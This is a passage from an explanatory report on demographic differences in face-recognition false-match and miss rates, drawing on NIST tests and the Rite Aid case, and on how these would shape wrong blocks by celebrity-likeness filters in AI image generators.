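On mugshots, Black faces had the lowest miss rates, and Asian and American Indian faces had higher rates than white ones. On the poorer border pictures, though, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates, especially if they were older. Grother and colleagues link the difference to image quality, since mugshots are taken with a photographic setup designed to work across races and border pictures are not. They also warn that the mugshot result may have little to do with race, because ageing causes many misses and the time between photographs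 may have differed between groups.

Misses were often more common for women and younger people, but there were so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues advise against any general statement about sex or age. The mugshots included 1.95 million mated pairs of Black men but only 10,995 of Asian women, so the figures for Asian women are less certain.

### Searching a gallery of mugshots

The 2019 study was also the first to measure demographic differences in gallery searches. Using 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. Not every algorithm showed this pattern, and the algorithms with the most equal rates were also among the most accurate.

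NIST set the thresholds for this test using white men, a choice it calls arbitrary. At the three thresholds, 0.3%, 3% and 30% of searches for white men who were not in the gallery wrongly returned someone. The results for other groups therefore show how far a system tuned on white men would depart from its target error rate for those groups.

A later NIST presentation gives false positive rates by sex and age for software that Canon submitted in October 2021. NIST set the threshold so that 0.1% of searches for men aged 30 to 45 gave a false positive. At that threshold, the rate was 0.88% for women of the same age and 3.05% for girls aged 12 to 15. It was 1.24% for women over 60 but 0.06% for men over 60, lower than for the younger men. False matches in gallery searches therefore don't always increase among the elderly. These rates also depend on how many people of each age the gallery contains.

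### The newer one-to-one results

NIST still tests one-to-one matching by demographic group. Its summary table, dated 5 March 2025, lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rate (FMR) among 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region, and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing people by age, sex and race, instead of at random, raised the FMR a hundredfold.

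In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed charts for two algorithms at the same nominal FMR, one from the Slovak company Innovatrics in March 2023 and one from the Chinese company CloudWalk in December 2020. He used the CloudWalk algorithm to ask whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. The table gives some of the rates in his charts, followed by ratios calculated from them. The ratios use NIST's method, a geometric mean across groups, but with one country representing each region. The last two rows average over Poland, China, India and Kenya.

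| False match rate or ratio | Innovatrics, 2023 | CloudWalk, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Chinese men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Polish women over 65 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 660 |
| Indian women over 65 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 150 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 180 |
| Kenya compared with Poland | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| China compared with Poland | 11 times | 0.1 times |
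| India compared with Poland | 10 times | 2.6 times |
| Women compared with men | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Over 65 compared with 20 to 35 | 3.8 times | 6.1 times |

The Innovatrics software falsely matched elderly Nigerian women nearly 300 times as often as young Polish men. This ratio is approximate because Grother's figures for the young Polish men vary between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 24,000. CloudWalk's software falsely matched elderly Indian women about 500 times as often as young Chinese men.

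Age and sex matter as much as birthplace in these results. With the Innovatrics software, elderly Polish women had a higher error rate than young Chinese men, although Poland had the lowest rates overall. A breakdown by race alone, or one that combined all women, would not show this.

Every Innovatrics rate in the table is above the nominal 1 in 33,000, even the rate for young Polish men, so the nominal rate is a poor guide to how often the software confuses two people of the same sex, age and country. For the 2019 mugshot tests, NIST took the threshold from a separate experiment, so the nominal rate was not an average of the groups in the results.

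Another of Grother's charts shows how often the Innovatrics software confuses young men from the same country or from different countries. The software falsely matched two Ghanaians about once in 1,550 comparisons, a Ghanaian with a Nigerian about once in 2,400, a Ghanaian with a Haitian about once in 4,600, and a Ghanaian with a Kenyan about once in 8,500. Many Haitians have West African ancestry, which may explain why the software confused Ghanaians with Haitians more often than with Kenyans. The rate between Ghanaians and Poles was about one in a million, the lowest value the chart shows.

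### The newer gallery results

NIST tests gallery searches on about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It compares good application photographs with a gallery of medium-quality border pictures. NIST's guide to the results, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of East European women. In another example, West African women had about 19 times the East European rate.

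These ratios partly reflect who is in the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST (2022) explains that a group's FPIR depends on its false match rate with each group in the gallery and on the number of people in each of those groups. Compared with East European women, East Asian women had more than three times as many chances to match someone of their own group, and West African women had fewer than half as many.

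Dividing each ratio by the relative size of the group roughly corrects for group size, assuming that most false matches happen within a group and that the software compares each template separately. The ratio of 200 then falls to about 60, and the ratio of 19 rises to about 50. By this estimate, the two groups' faces were about equally hard to tell apart, although one group had ten times the false positive rate of the other. A developer who applied either of NIST's uncorrected ratios to a gallery with a different mix of people would get the wrong answer.

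### Reducing fifty rates to one number

Each algorithm has 50 rates, so developers and buyers want a summary measure. NIST discusses several in Interagency Report 8429, and the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires two of them.

The first divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of *n* rates is the *n*th root of their product, so for rates *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the measure is

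max(*r*ᵢ) / (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The first measure equals 1 if every group has the same rate. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A common version divides the average difference between two groups' rates by twice the average rate. It is 0 if all the rates are equal and 1 if one group has all the errors.

The same set of error rates can look mildly or severely unequal depending on the measure. For example, Grother's chart comparing countries gives these Innovatrics rates for men aged 20 to 35: 1 in 24,000 for Poland, 1 in 3,700 for India, 1 in 2,700 for Kenya, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. Ghana's rate, the highest, is 2.3 times the geometric mean of about 1 in 3,600, but more than 15 times Poland's. The Gini coefficient is 0.40.

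An improvement for one group also affects the measures differently. If the Polish rate fell tenfold and the others stayed the same, the first measure would rise from 2.3 to 3.7 because the geometric mean would fall, even though nobody would be worse off. The Gini coefficient would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43 because the Polish rate was already small. If the Polish rate fell to zero, the geometric mean would also be zero and the first measure would be undefined. A NIST (2022) presentation on the draft standard lists this as an unresolved question.

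Neither measure reflects how common errors are, because both results would be the same if all five rates were a hundred times higher. A buyer who compared algorithms only by these measures could choose one that made many more false matches for every group, so the worst group's actual rate should appear beside the two measures.

When applied to real algorithms, the first measure shows much more variation in false matches than in misses. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that almost all scores for misses were between 1 and 2, while scores for false matches ran from slightly over 6 to over 300. Corsight, which was promoting its software as a leader in reducing bias, scored 1.01 for misses and 20.63 for false matches.

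### Why false matches differ

NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomically similar faces, and finds them even among pristine photos. False match rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to one group's impostor pairs (photos of two different people) than to another's. One possible reason, according to NIST, is that the training data had too few faces from the higher-scoring group. A network trained on few photos of elderly Nigerian women, for example, may not learn which features distinguish them from one another.

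A modest difference in scores between groups can cause a very large ratio between their FMRs because the threshold is so far above the average impostor score. If impostor scores followed a bell curve, an FMR of 0.00003 would put the threshold about four standard deviations above the average. A group whose scores averaged half a standard deviation higher would have an FMR seven times as high, and a group whose scores averaged a full standard deviation higher would have an FMR 43 times as high. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but high scores become rarer in a similar way.

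In this example, the ratio also depends on the threshold. At an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, the same shift of one standard deviation would multiply false matches by 18 instead of 43, but the absolute gap would be far wider, with rates of 1.8% and 0.1%. A company can therefore make its ratios look better by lowering the threshold, even though this adds false matches for every group, especially the group that already had the most.

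The contrast between Innovatrics and CloudWalk suggests that error differences depend on the software as well as the faces. Both charts use application photographs. CloudWalk's software falsely matched Chinese men about a tenth as often as Polish men, which would be unexpected if Chinese men were simply harder to tell apart.

This comparison also helps address a doubt about the data. The Security Industry Association notes that one of the most accurate algorithms in 2019 had an FMR of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for those born in neighbouring Ethiopia, where most people have closely related ancestry. The association suggests that labelling errors or different photographic conditions contributed to the difference. For example, if a collection lists one person under two identities, a correct match between them counts as a false one.

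But faulty records would affect every accurate algorithm, so they can't explain why Innovatrics had a rate of 1 in 2,500 for young Chinese men when CloudWalk's was only 1 in 76,000. They are harder to rule out for elderly Nigerian women, because both algorithms had high rates for that group. Faulty records could account for some of those matches, or both developers may have had too few such faces to train on.

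Grother and colleagues did not try to explain their results. They trained no algorithms and did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone might itself be less accurate for some groups. Differences in training data are a plausible explanation and fit the Chinese results, but NIST can't confirm this from its tests because developers submit finished software.

### Why misses differ

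Missed matches depend strongly on how the photograph is taken. NIST gives the examples of poor lighting that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person and so captures the face at an angle. The same algorithm can therefore miss people in one group more often in airport photos but miss all groups at similar rates in studio photos.

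NIST designed its current table of misses to include such problems. The table gives results by region of birth for comparisons between medium-quality airport entry photographs and good reference portraits. Its threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 0.00001, is stricter than the one used in the table of false matches, so the two tables don't show both error rates for a system at the same setting.

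A group will have more false matches but fewer misses if an algorithm gives higher scores to all pairs of pictures from that group, including pairs showing the same person. Grother and colleagues cite a study led by the Florida Institute of Technology that found this for African Americans in mugshots. Poor photographs can instead give such a group more misses by lowering the scores of pairs showing the same person, as may have happened with African-born travellers in the border pictures.

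### Are the differences "undetectable" in the best software?

Industry groups drew a more favourable conclusion from the 2019 study. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, wrote in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association said much the same.

The word comes from Grother and colleagues, who used it more narrowly, for false positives in gallery searches with software from some developers. They named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. These algorithms also kept their false positive rates roughly constant as the gallery grew. They note that a gallery gives software a way to reduce demographic differences that isn't available in one-to-one matching. The finding doesn't extend to software that compares two faces in isolation.

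Later results support a modest version of the claim for gallery searches. In one example in NIST's guide, no group's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was more than three times that of East European women. A threefold difference is detectable, but much smaller than a 200-fold one.

The claim does not hold for one-to-one matching. Even with the best algorithm that Biometric Update described, the worst group's error rate was more than six times the geometric mean across groups. Grother concluded in 2021 that all algorithms have demographic differentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*.

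Vendors continue to announce better results. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports Idemia's claim that its false match rates were nearly identical between groups in one-to-one tests. That is hard to reconcile with a best score of six unless Idemia had improved greatly or was comparing fewer groups. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* says that its software missed less than 0.65% of same-person photo pairs in every group in June 2023. For false matches, where groups differ most, Paravision claims the lowest worst-case rate of any developer but doesn't state the rate.

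High accuracy is also a weaker guarantee of small demographic differences than the industry replies suggest. Grother and colleagues expect more accurate software to show smaller differences because it makes fewer errors. But NIST's one-to-one table lists a summary miss rate to help readers find the more accurate algorithms first, and the 2019 report says that developers' main incentive in NIST's tests is to reduce misses. CloudWalk's algorithm had a very low miss rate, yet its false matches still had a 500-fold range across demographic groups.

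### Do small rates make large ratios unimportant?

The industry also argues that absolute error rates are low. The Security Industry Association notes that only 4 of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had an FMR above 1% for any group by sex or race. Outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between countries were also below 1%. A system can therefore have a hundredfold difference in FMR between groups and still have an FMR below 1% for each of them.

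Citing the low error rates is a fair correction to reports that give only the ratio, but the rates are low partly because the groups are broad. In Grother's newer results, the Innovatrics software had a false match rate of 1.4% for Nigerian women over 65, at a threshold meant to give 0.003%. An average across all Nigerians, or all women, would have hidden that high rate.

Whether an error rate is low also depends on how many comparisons the software makes. The association's examples involve few people: a flight with 250 passengers and a building that two dozen people may enter. Its example algorithm had an FMR of 0.1% for Black women and about 0.01% for white men. At those rates, a search against 1,000 people of the same race and sex would give a false match for 63% of Black women and 10% of white men, according to the gallery formula.

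## Which users and which requested faces would bear the wrong blocks?

A company's gallery of protected people would include more than one race and sex. It might contain thousands of white American actors and politicians but only a few dozen people from West Africa. Software that often confuses West African women with one another would then wrongly block few images of invented West African women, because the gallery would contain few people for them to match.

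Who bears the wrong blocks depends on how often the software confuses two people from the same group, how many protected people belong to that group, and how often users request faces from that group. NIST notes that demographic differences in a search grow when the affected group appears both in the gallery and among the faces searched.

### Combining error rates with the gallery

In its 2022 note, NIST extends the gallery formula to cover several demographic groups, following work by Yevgeniy Sirotin and colleagues. Let *N*(*h*) be the number of protected people in group *h*, and let FMR(*g*, *h*) be the false match rate between a face from group *g* and a face from group *h*. For an innocent picture of a face from group *g*, the expected number of false matches is

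*E*(*g*) = Σₕ *N*(*h*) × FMR(*g*, *h*),

where the sum runs over every group in the gallery. When the result is small, it is close to the share of innocent pictures that the system wrongly blocks.

Suppose a company protects 10,000 people from two groups, A and B. The software falsely matches two people from A once in a million comparisons (0.000001) and two people from B 20 times as often (0.00002). It falsely matches a person from A with a person from B only once in 10 million comparisons (0.0000001). All these numbers are invented. If the gallery contains 8,000 people from A and 2,000 from B, the expected number of false matches for a face from B is

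2,000 × 0.00002 + 8,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0408.

The table gives the results for this gallery and for one with fewer people from B.

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per picture, group A | Expected false matches per picture, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 from A and 2,000 from B | 0.0082 | 0.0408 |
| 9,800 from A and 200 from B | 0.0098 | 0.0050 |

A picture of someone from B is about five times as likely to be wrongly blocked as a picture of someone from A with the first gallery, and about half as likely with the second, although the software is the same. The two groups have equal rates when about 430 people in the gallery, or 4%, are from B.

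A group can be a minority in the gallery and still have most of the false matches. NIST gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software confuses two women 100 times as often as two men. The expected number of false matches per search is 0.2 for a woman and 0.008 for a man.

B's rate falls between the two galleries only because the company protects 1,800 fewer people from B, so anyone can now generate pictures of those people without triggering the block. A low rate of wrong blocks for a group may simply mean that the company protects few of its members.

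How often users request each group affects the total number of wrong blocks, but not the risk for any one picture. If users of the first gallery generate a million innocent pictures and 90% show people from A, the system makes about 7,400 false matches for A and 4,100 for B. Group B accounts for a tenth of the pictures but more than a third of the false matches. A company that looked only at totals would conclude that A was worse off, even though a user requesting a picture of someone from B would face five times the risk.

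The reversal in the second gallery also depends on the software rarely matching people from different groups. If it wrongly matched an A face with a B face once in a million comparisons, as often as it wrongly matches two people from A, a picture of someone from B would again have the higher risk, at 0.0138 compared with 0.0100 for someone from A.

### How rare are matches between groups?

In most tests, false matches are much rarer between dissimilar groups than within a group. *The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity on the Imposter Distributions* (Howard, Sirotin and Vemury, 2019) tested one commercial algorithm and found that its false match rate was over 400 times higher for people who shared an age group, gender and race. The paper calls this tendency "broad homogeneity". Older White men had the highest rate, an exception to the pattern in most of NIST's results.

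The same research group then tested another five commercial algorithms on 333 volunteers, most of whom described themselves as Black or White (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*). The group looked at the highest 1% of each volunteer's scores against other people, since these cause false matches. With all five algorithms, these scores were higher when the other people shared the volunteer's gender and race. An iris-recognition algorithm did not show this pattern.

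One reason is that some features, such as the shape of the nose, differ on average between men and women and between people of different ancestry. A network that uses those features to tell individuals apart will also give somewhat higher scores to strangers who share them. Howard and colleagues estimated that patterns linked to race and gender accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores. They point out that such similarity alone seldom raises the false match rate to an unacceptable level when software compares two faces, but small increases add up in a large gallery.

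*Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022) reports that 80% of the false positives in its face-recognition data were between people of the same race and gender, and that NIST found the same tendency in all 138 algorithms it examined. The other 20% still matter for a group with few protected people. In the second gallery above, about a fifth of the false matches for B are with protected people from A. NIST also found significant false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20, so a gallery of young male pop stars could cause wrong blocks on pictures of teenage girls.

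Face-matching systems mostly confuse people with others in their own demographic group. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* that two groups can therefore have the same error rate when each is searched against its own members, but different rates when both are searched against a gallery dominated by one of them. For example, if most people on a wanted list are men, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to match someone on it.

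### An experiment with lopsided galleries

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch tested this prediction in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (2021) by building galleries with different mixes of people. They took portraits of about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic collection, and removed twins, duplicates and mislabeled pictures. They ran ArcFace at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

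At that threshold, the rate was 0.414% between two women, 0.115% between two men and 0.031% between a woman and a man. It was 0.166% between two dark-skinned people, 0.021% between two light-skinned people and 0.004% between a dark-skinned person and a light-skinned person. Drozdowski and colleagues then searched galleries of up to 2,000 people for people who were not in them, and repeated each test ten times with different people enrolled.

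The table gives approximate percentages for galleries of 100 people. They come from applying the formula to these false match rates, then correcting for the differences Drozdowski and colleagues report between the formula's results and those of their experiment.

| People in the gallery | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| 50 women and 50 men | Women 17%, men 6% |
| 10 women and 90 men | Women 6%, men 9% |
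| 50 dark-skinned and 50 light-skinned people | Dark-skinned 7%, light-skinned 2% |
| 10 dark-skinned and 90 light-skinned people | Dark-skinned 2%, light-skinned 4% |

In both comparisons, the group with the lower one-to-one error rate had more false matches once it made up 90% of the gallery. The mix had to be very uneven for this to happen, since men and women had nearly the same rate when men made up 75% of the gallery. The existing gap widened when most of the gallery was women or dark-skinned people.

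The formula predicted the ratios between groups better than the rates themselves. For a gallery of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it overestimated the share of women with a false match by 21 percentage points, as would be expected if some faces match many people at once. But it underestimated the rates for light-skinned people. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that lookalikes in the collection may explain this, but they did not test it.

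The experiment shows that a gallery's mix can reverse the order of two groups with a real recogniser. The percentages would be very different in a likeness block, though, because the experiment used a much looser threshold than a company with a large gallery could use. The experiment also covered only one recogniser and one collection of photographs. It compared the sexes and skin tones separately, so it gives no result for combined groups such as dark-skinned women.

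### Who is in the galleries?

Applying the formula to a real image generator requires knowing how many protected people belong to each group. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes this for its restrictions on public figures, and YouTube doesn't publish it for people who enrol. A list of heads of state would consist mostly of men, while a list of pop singers might include many young women. An opt-out list would reflect who had heard of it and asked to join. The wrong blocks could therefore fall on different groups at different companies, even if they all used the same recogniser.

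NIST's gallery results, corrected for group size as before, can be used to estimate the effect of a given list. NIST calls the corrected rate an "implied FMR". In one example, the implied FMR was about 1 in 16 million for East European women and about 60 times that for West African women.

Suppose a company used that software in a likeness block that protected 9,000 East European women and 100 West African women. Ignoring matches between the groups, the expected number of false matches would be 0.00057 for a picture of an East European woman and 0.00038 for a picture of a West African woman. The East European figure would be higher despite a per-comparison false match rate 60 times lower. If the company added 900 West African women, their figure would rise to 0.0038, nearly seven times the East European one. A company that began protecting West African celebrities could therefore create a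 large disparity that its earlier tests had not detected.

Age also matters, because when a group has a very high false match rate, protecting only a few of its members can be enough to affect the rest. At the rates Grother showed for the Innovatrics software, protecting 18 Nigerian women over 65 would cause as many false matches for pictures of other Nigerian women that age as protecting roughly 4,000 to 6,000 Polish men aged 20 to 35 would for pictures of other young Polish men.

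### Users who ask for invented faces

The formula gives the risk for a requested face, which may belong to a different group from the user. The block depends on the face in the picture, so a designer in Warsaw who asks for Nigerian faces for a Nigerian bank's advertisements would have the error rate for Nigerian faces. A Nigerian novelist who sets a story in Poland and asks mostly for Polish faces would have the rate for Polish ones.

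People may well ask for faces like their own more often than for other faces, but the companies don't say how often in their published reports. If users from A and B each ask for their own group 70% of the time and the other group 30% of the time, the chance of a false match with the first gallery in the example is about 1.8% per picture for users from A and 3.1% for users from B. The fivefold difference between requested faces becomes a less than twofold difference between users. The difference between users would disappear if everyone asked for the two groups equally often.

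A company checking for unequal treatment could miss a large difference in refusals between groups of requested faces if it compared refusals only by its users' race or country. For example, the designer's wrong blocks would count towards Poland's rate.

Someone who asks for "a nurse" or "a person on a bus" has not chosen a race, and perhaps not a sex or an age, so the generator determines how often each group appears. If a company changed its model to draw a wider range of people, it could alter how wrong blocks are spread across groups without changing the recogniser or the gallery.

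### People whose own faces match

When users edit photographs of themselves, the requested face and the user belong to the same group. NIST's results apply more directly here because the software compares two photographs of real people, but those results don't establish whether the company uses a face matcher for uploads.

At an error rate of 4%, about 1 in 25 pictures of invented faces is wrongly blocked, and the user can usually ask for a different face. When users edit their own photographs, the same rate means that about 1 user in 25 resembles a protected person closely enough to match. Most of that user's photographs are likely to score high against the same protected person, so the system may refuse nearly all of their edits. With the first gallery, this would happen to about 4% of users from B and 0.8% of users from A. An average over all edits would not show that a few people could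 hardly use the product.

Wrong blocks can affect private people who resemble a celebrity, even if they never use an image generator. If a friend uploads a group photograph to make a birthday card, the generator may refuse it because of that one person's face. A small business may be unable to use pictures of its own receptionist. A wrong match is more likely if the gallery contains many people of the same demographic group and age. The tests on lookalikes showed that raising the threshold helps these people less than it helps most users.

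The same resemblance may sometimes protect a private person. If someone tries to make a fake nude of a woman who looks like a protected actress, the system may block the image even though the woman isn't in the gallery. In that case the false match prevents harm, which is another reason not to treat all false matches as equally bad.

### Protected people whose depictions get through

A threshold that causes more wrong blocks for one group may protect that group's celebrities better, or it may also miss images of them. This depends on how high two pictures of the same person score.

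*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared several matchers and found the first pattern. At a given threshold, African-American faces generally had a lower false non-match rate than Caucasian faces. With one network, the average scores for same-person and different-person pairs were 6.69 standard deviations apart for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians. The network therefore separated people about equally well in both groups, but the two groups' scores fell at different points on the scale. A likeness block that used such a matcher with a single threshold would wrongly block more pictures of invented Black people and miss fewer pictures of protected Black people.

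One-to-many searches can show a similar result. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found the widest separation between correct and incorrect top matches for African-American men, followed by Caucasian men. The paper infers that African-American men should have the fewest false positives, other things being equal, but warns that this measure may miss differences among the rare highest scores. Those scores cause wrong blocks, so the inference is weaker evidence than a direct count of false matches.

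Women may have higher rates of both false matches and missed matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that in all three groups it compared, Caucasian, African-American and Asian, ArcFace gave women higher impostor scores (similarity between different people) and lower mated scores (similarity between images of the same person) than men. If the same threshold applied to everyone, users who asked for invented women would have more pictures blocked, and more depictions of protected women would be missed. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those depictions but block more pictures of invented women.

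These results come from photographs, and the misses may not carry over to generated pictures. Some occur because the camera underexposes dark skin, whereas a generator creates its own lighting. But the generator may draw some celebrities less accurately than others, and in the NAMESAKES study ArcFace's scores agreed less well with human judgments for Black and Asian celebrities. A recognisable picture of a Black actress could therefore go unblocked because the matcher scored it low.

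### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid's use of face recognition in its US pharmacies illustrates how error rates, a gallery and the choice of whom to search can combine outside a laboratory. From 2012 to 2020, the company used the technology to compare customers with a list of people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, took Rite Aid to court in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) says the list held at least tens of thousands of people and the system produced thousands of false matches.

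Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The company disagreed with the allegations about the technology (Morse, *Rite Aid settles FTC complaint on use of AI recognition technology*), and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

According to the complaint, about 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. So even software with equal error rates across groups would have scanned, and wrongly flagged, a disproportionate number of customers in those areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to this choice of locations, along with poor photographs and inadequate staff training. In an image generator, the mix of faces that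 users request would have the same effect as the choice of shops.

The FTC also presents evidence that the errors were unequal across groups. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in mostly white areas. The same was true of alerts for people on the list with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. In its press release, the FTC goes further, saying the system was more likely to produce false positives in Black and Asian areas. That is a reasonable inference, but the complaint doesn't include a false match rate for any group. Rite Aid would have struggled to calculate one, since its employees didn't record an outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

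Some entries in the list produced far more alerts than others. Employees in the Bronx added one picture in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period. More than 99% of them came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match". A single poor reference photograph could cause a similar run of wrong blocks in an image generator, and the people affected would depend on whose faces it resembled.

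False matches at Rite Aid did much more harm than a blocked image would. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of their families and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". False matches usually occur between people of the same race, but this one did not, so low false match rates between groups on good portraits may be a poor guide to the rates on low-quality pictures.

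The Rite Aid case is evidence that unequal false matches can affect the public when a company doesn't measure them, but it doesn't show how often they occur in image generators, where the pictures, the galleries and probably the software are different.

### From photographs to generated faces

NIST's tests compare photographs with other photographs, but a likeness block usually compares a generated face with a photograph. A generator that draws the faces of some groups with little variety could make the differences in error rates between groups larger or smaller, and NIST's tests can't show which.

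NIST says that poor-quality photographs may increase or reduce demographic differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have yet to describe this effect fully. NIST's tests don't cover soft focus, heavy retouching or painted styles, which are common in generated pictures.

Even the demographic groups NIST uses are hard to apply to generated faces. NIST knows where the people in its photographs were born, but a generated person has no birthplace, so a tester would have to classify her by the words in the prompt or by how viewers see her. These can disagree, for example if the prompt asks for a Kenyan woman and viewers take the result for an African American. The appropriate false match rate would depend on the face itself, which neither label describes exactly.

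Some face-search software doesn't follow the formula, and a multimodal monitor could produce a different pattern again. A monitor that recognises celebrities from its training has no list of templates to count, and its errors may depend on how often each person appeared in the training data and in what setting. It might miss depictions of a star who is famous in Lagos but rare in that data, while causing few wrong blocks on women who look like her. It might also rely on hair, clothes or a stage and name a celebrity whose face is quite different. Gemini brought up Jennifer Lawrence in connection with a picture of a dark-skinned woman, a kind of comparison that would be very unlikely under the formula.

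A direct test would measure how often a generator blocks images of invented people from different groups, and how often it catches images of real celebrities from the same groups. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published such a test for its image generators. NIST's figures are a good reason to suspect that rates of wrong blocks differ between groups, especially where a company uses an ordinary face matcher, but they can't show which group has the most wrong blocks in any particular product.

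## What can reduce wrong blocks and make them less unequal?

A company that finds wrong blocks are more common for some groups can change its threshold, its similarity scores, its matcher or what happens after a match. A change that reduces the total number of wrong blocks doesn't always narrow the gap between groups, and several of these changes leave some protected people less well protected.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

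A higher threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) for every group but misses more depictions. British police tried this with the face search on their national database, which returns only faces that score above a set threshold (UK National Physical Laboratory [NPL], 2025). At a low threshold, the laboratory found a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to the AI Incident Database.

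Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained of fewer investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, though some of the lost matches would have been false. In a likeness block, a higher threshold benefits users, so the complaints would come from protected people instead.

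In an earlier laboratory test of another program, NEC's NeoFace, Black people had significantly more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and below, but nobody had any at 0.64. A test without false positives can't show whether the groups' rates are equal, so ID Tech went too far in concluding that the higher setting completely eliminated the possibility of bias. A stricter threshold usually narrows the absolute gap between groups' false-positive rates but increases their ratio.

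### Separate thresholds for each group

In *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (2020), Robinson, Livitz and colleagues tested thresholds that vary by group. They collected 20,000 photographs of 800 people, 100 from each of eight groups: Asian, Black, Indian and White women and men. With one threshold for everyone, the recogniser SphereFace had false match rates up to about twice the target. A separate threshold for each group brought every rate close to the target.

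Robinson and colleagues also report slightly more correct matches in all eight groups. New thresholds alone can't achieve this, because a group that starts above the target FMR needs a higher threshold, which can only reduce its correct matches. The gain, usually a percentage point or less, probably comes from how the researchers calculated the rates.

Equalising false-match rates between groups can make miss rates less equal. Suppose that similarity scores follow bell curves and that two images of the same person score 0.50 on average in both group A and group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that images of two different people score 0 on average in A and 0.05 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

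| Thresholds | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 for both | 1 in 10,000 | 13.5 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.26 for A, 0.31 for B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.9% |

With separate thresholds, users who ask for faces from B no longer get more false matches, but the system misses over three times as many depictions of protected people from B. If B's mated scores were also 0.05 higher, separate thresholds would equalise both error rates. The study of African-American and Caucasian faces described earlier found roughly that pattern, but other matchers differ. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the recogniser AdaFace with each group's FMR set to 1 in 10,000. It missed 10.4% of mated pairs of African faces, 5.2% of Caucasian ones and about 4% of Asian and Indian ones.

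Equal false match rates and equal miss rates conflict with a third aim, which is for match probabilities to mean the same thing in every group. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that a system can't in practice achieve all three. In the earlier example with an FPIR of 1%, 51% of blocks were wrong when 1% of pictures depicted a protected person, and 91% were wrong when 0.1% did. If 1% were the share for group A and 0.1% the share for group B, a block would be more likely to be wrong in group B even though the two groups' error rates were equal. A company therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

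Group thresholds also require the system to know which demographic group a face belongs to. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), a follow-up to the study by Robinson and colleagues, calls this impractical for most uses. For an invented face, the system would have to guess the group, and if it guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong threshold. Salvador and colleagues add that privacy or discrimination rules might forbid using group labels.

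### Adjusting scores without group labels

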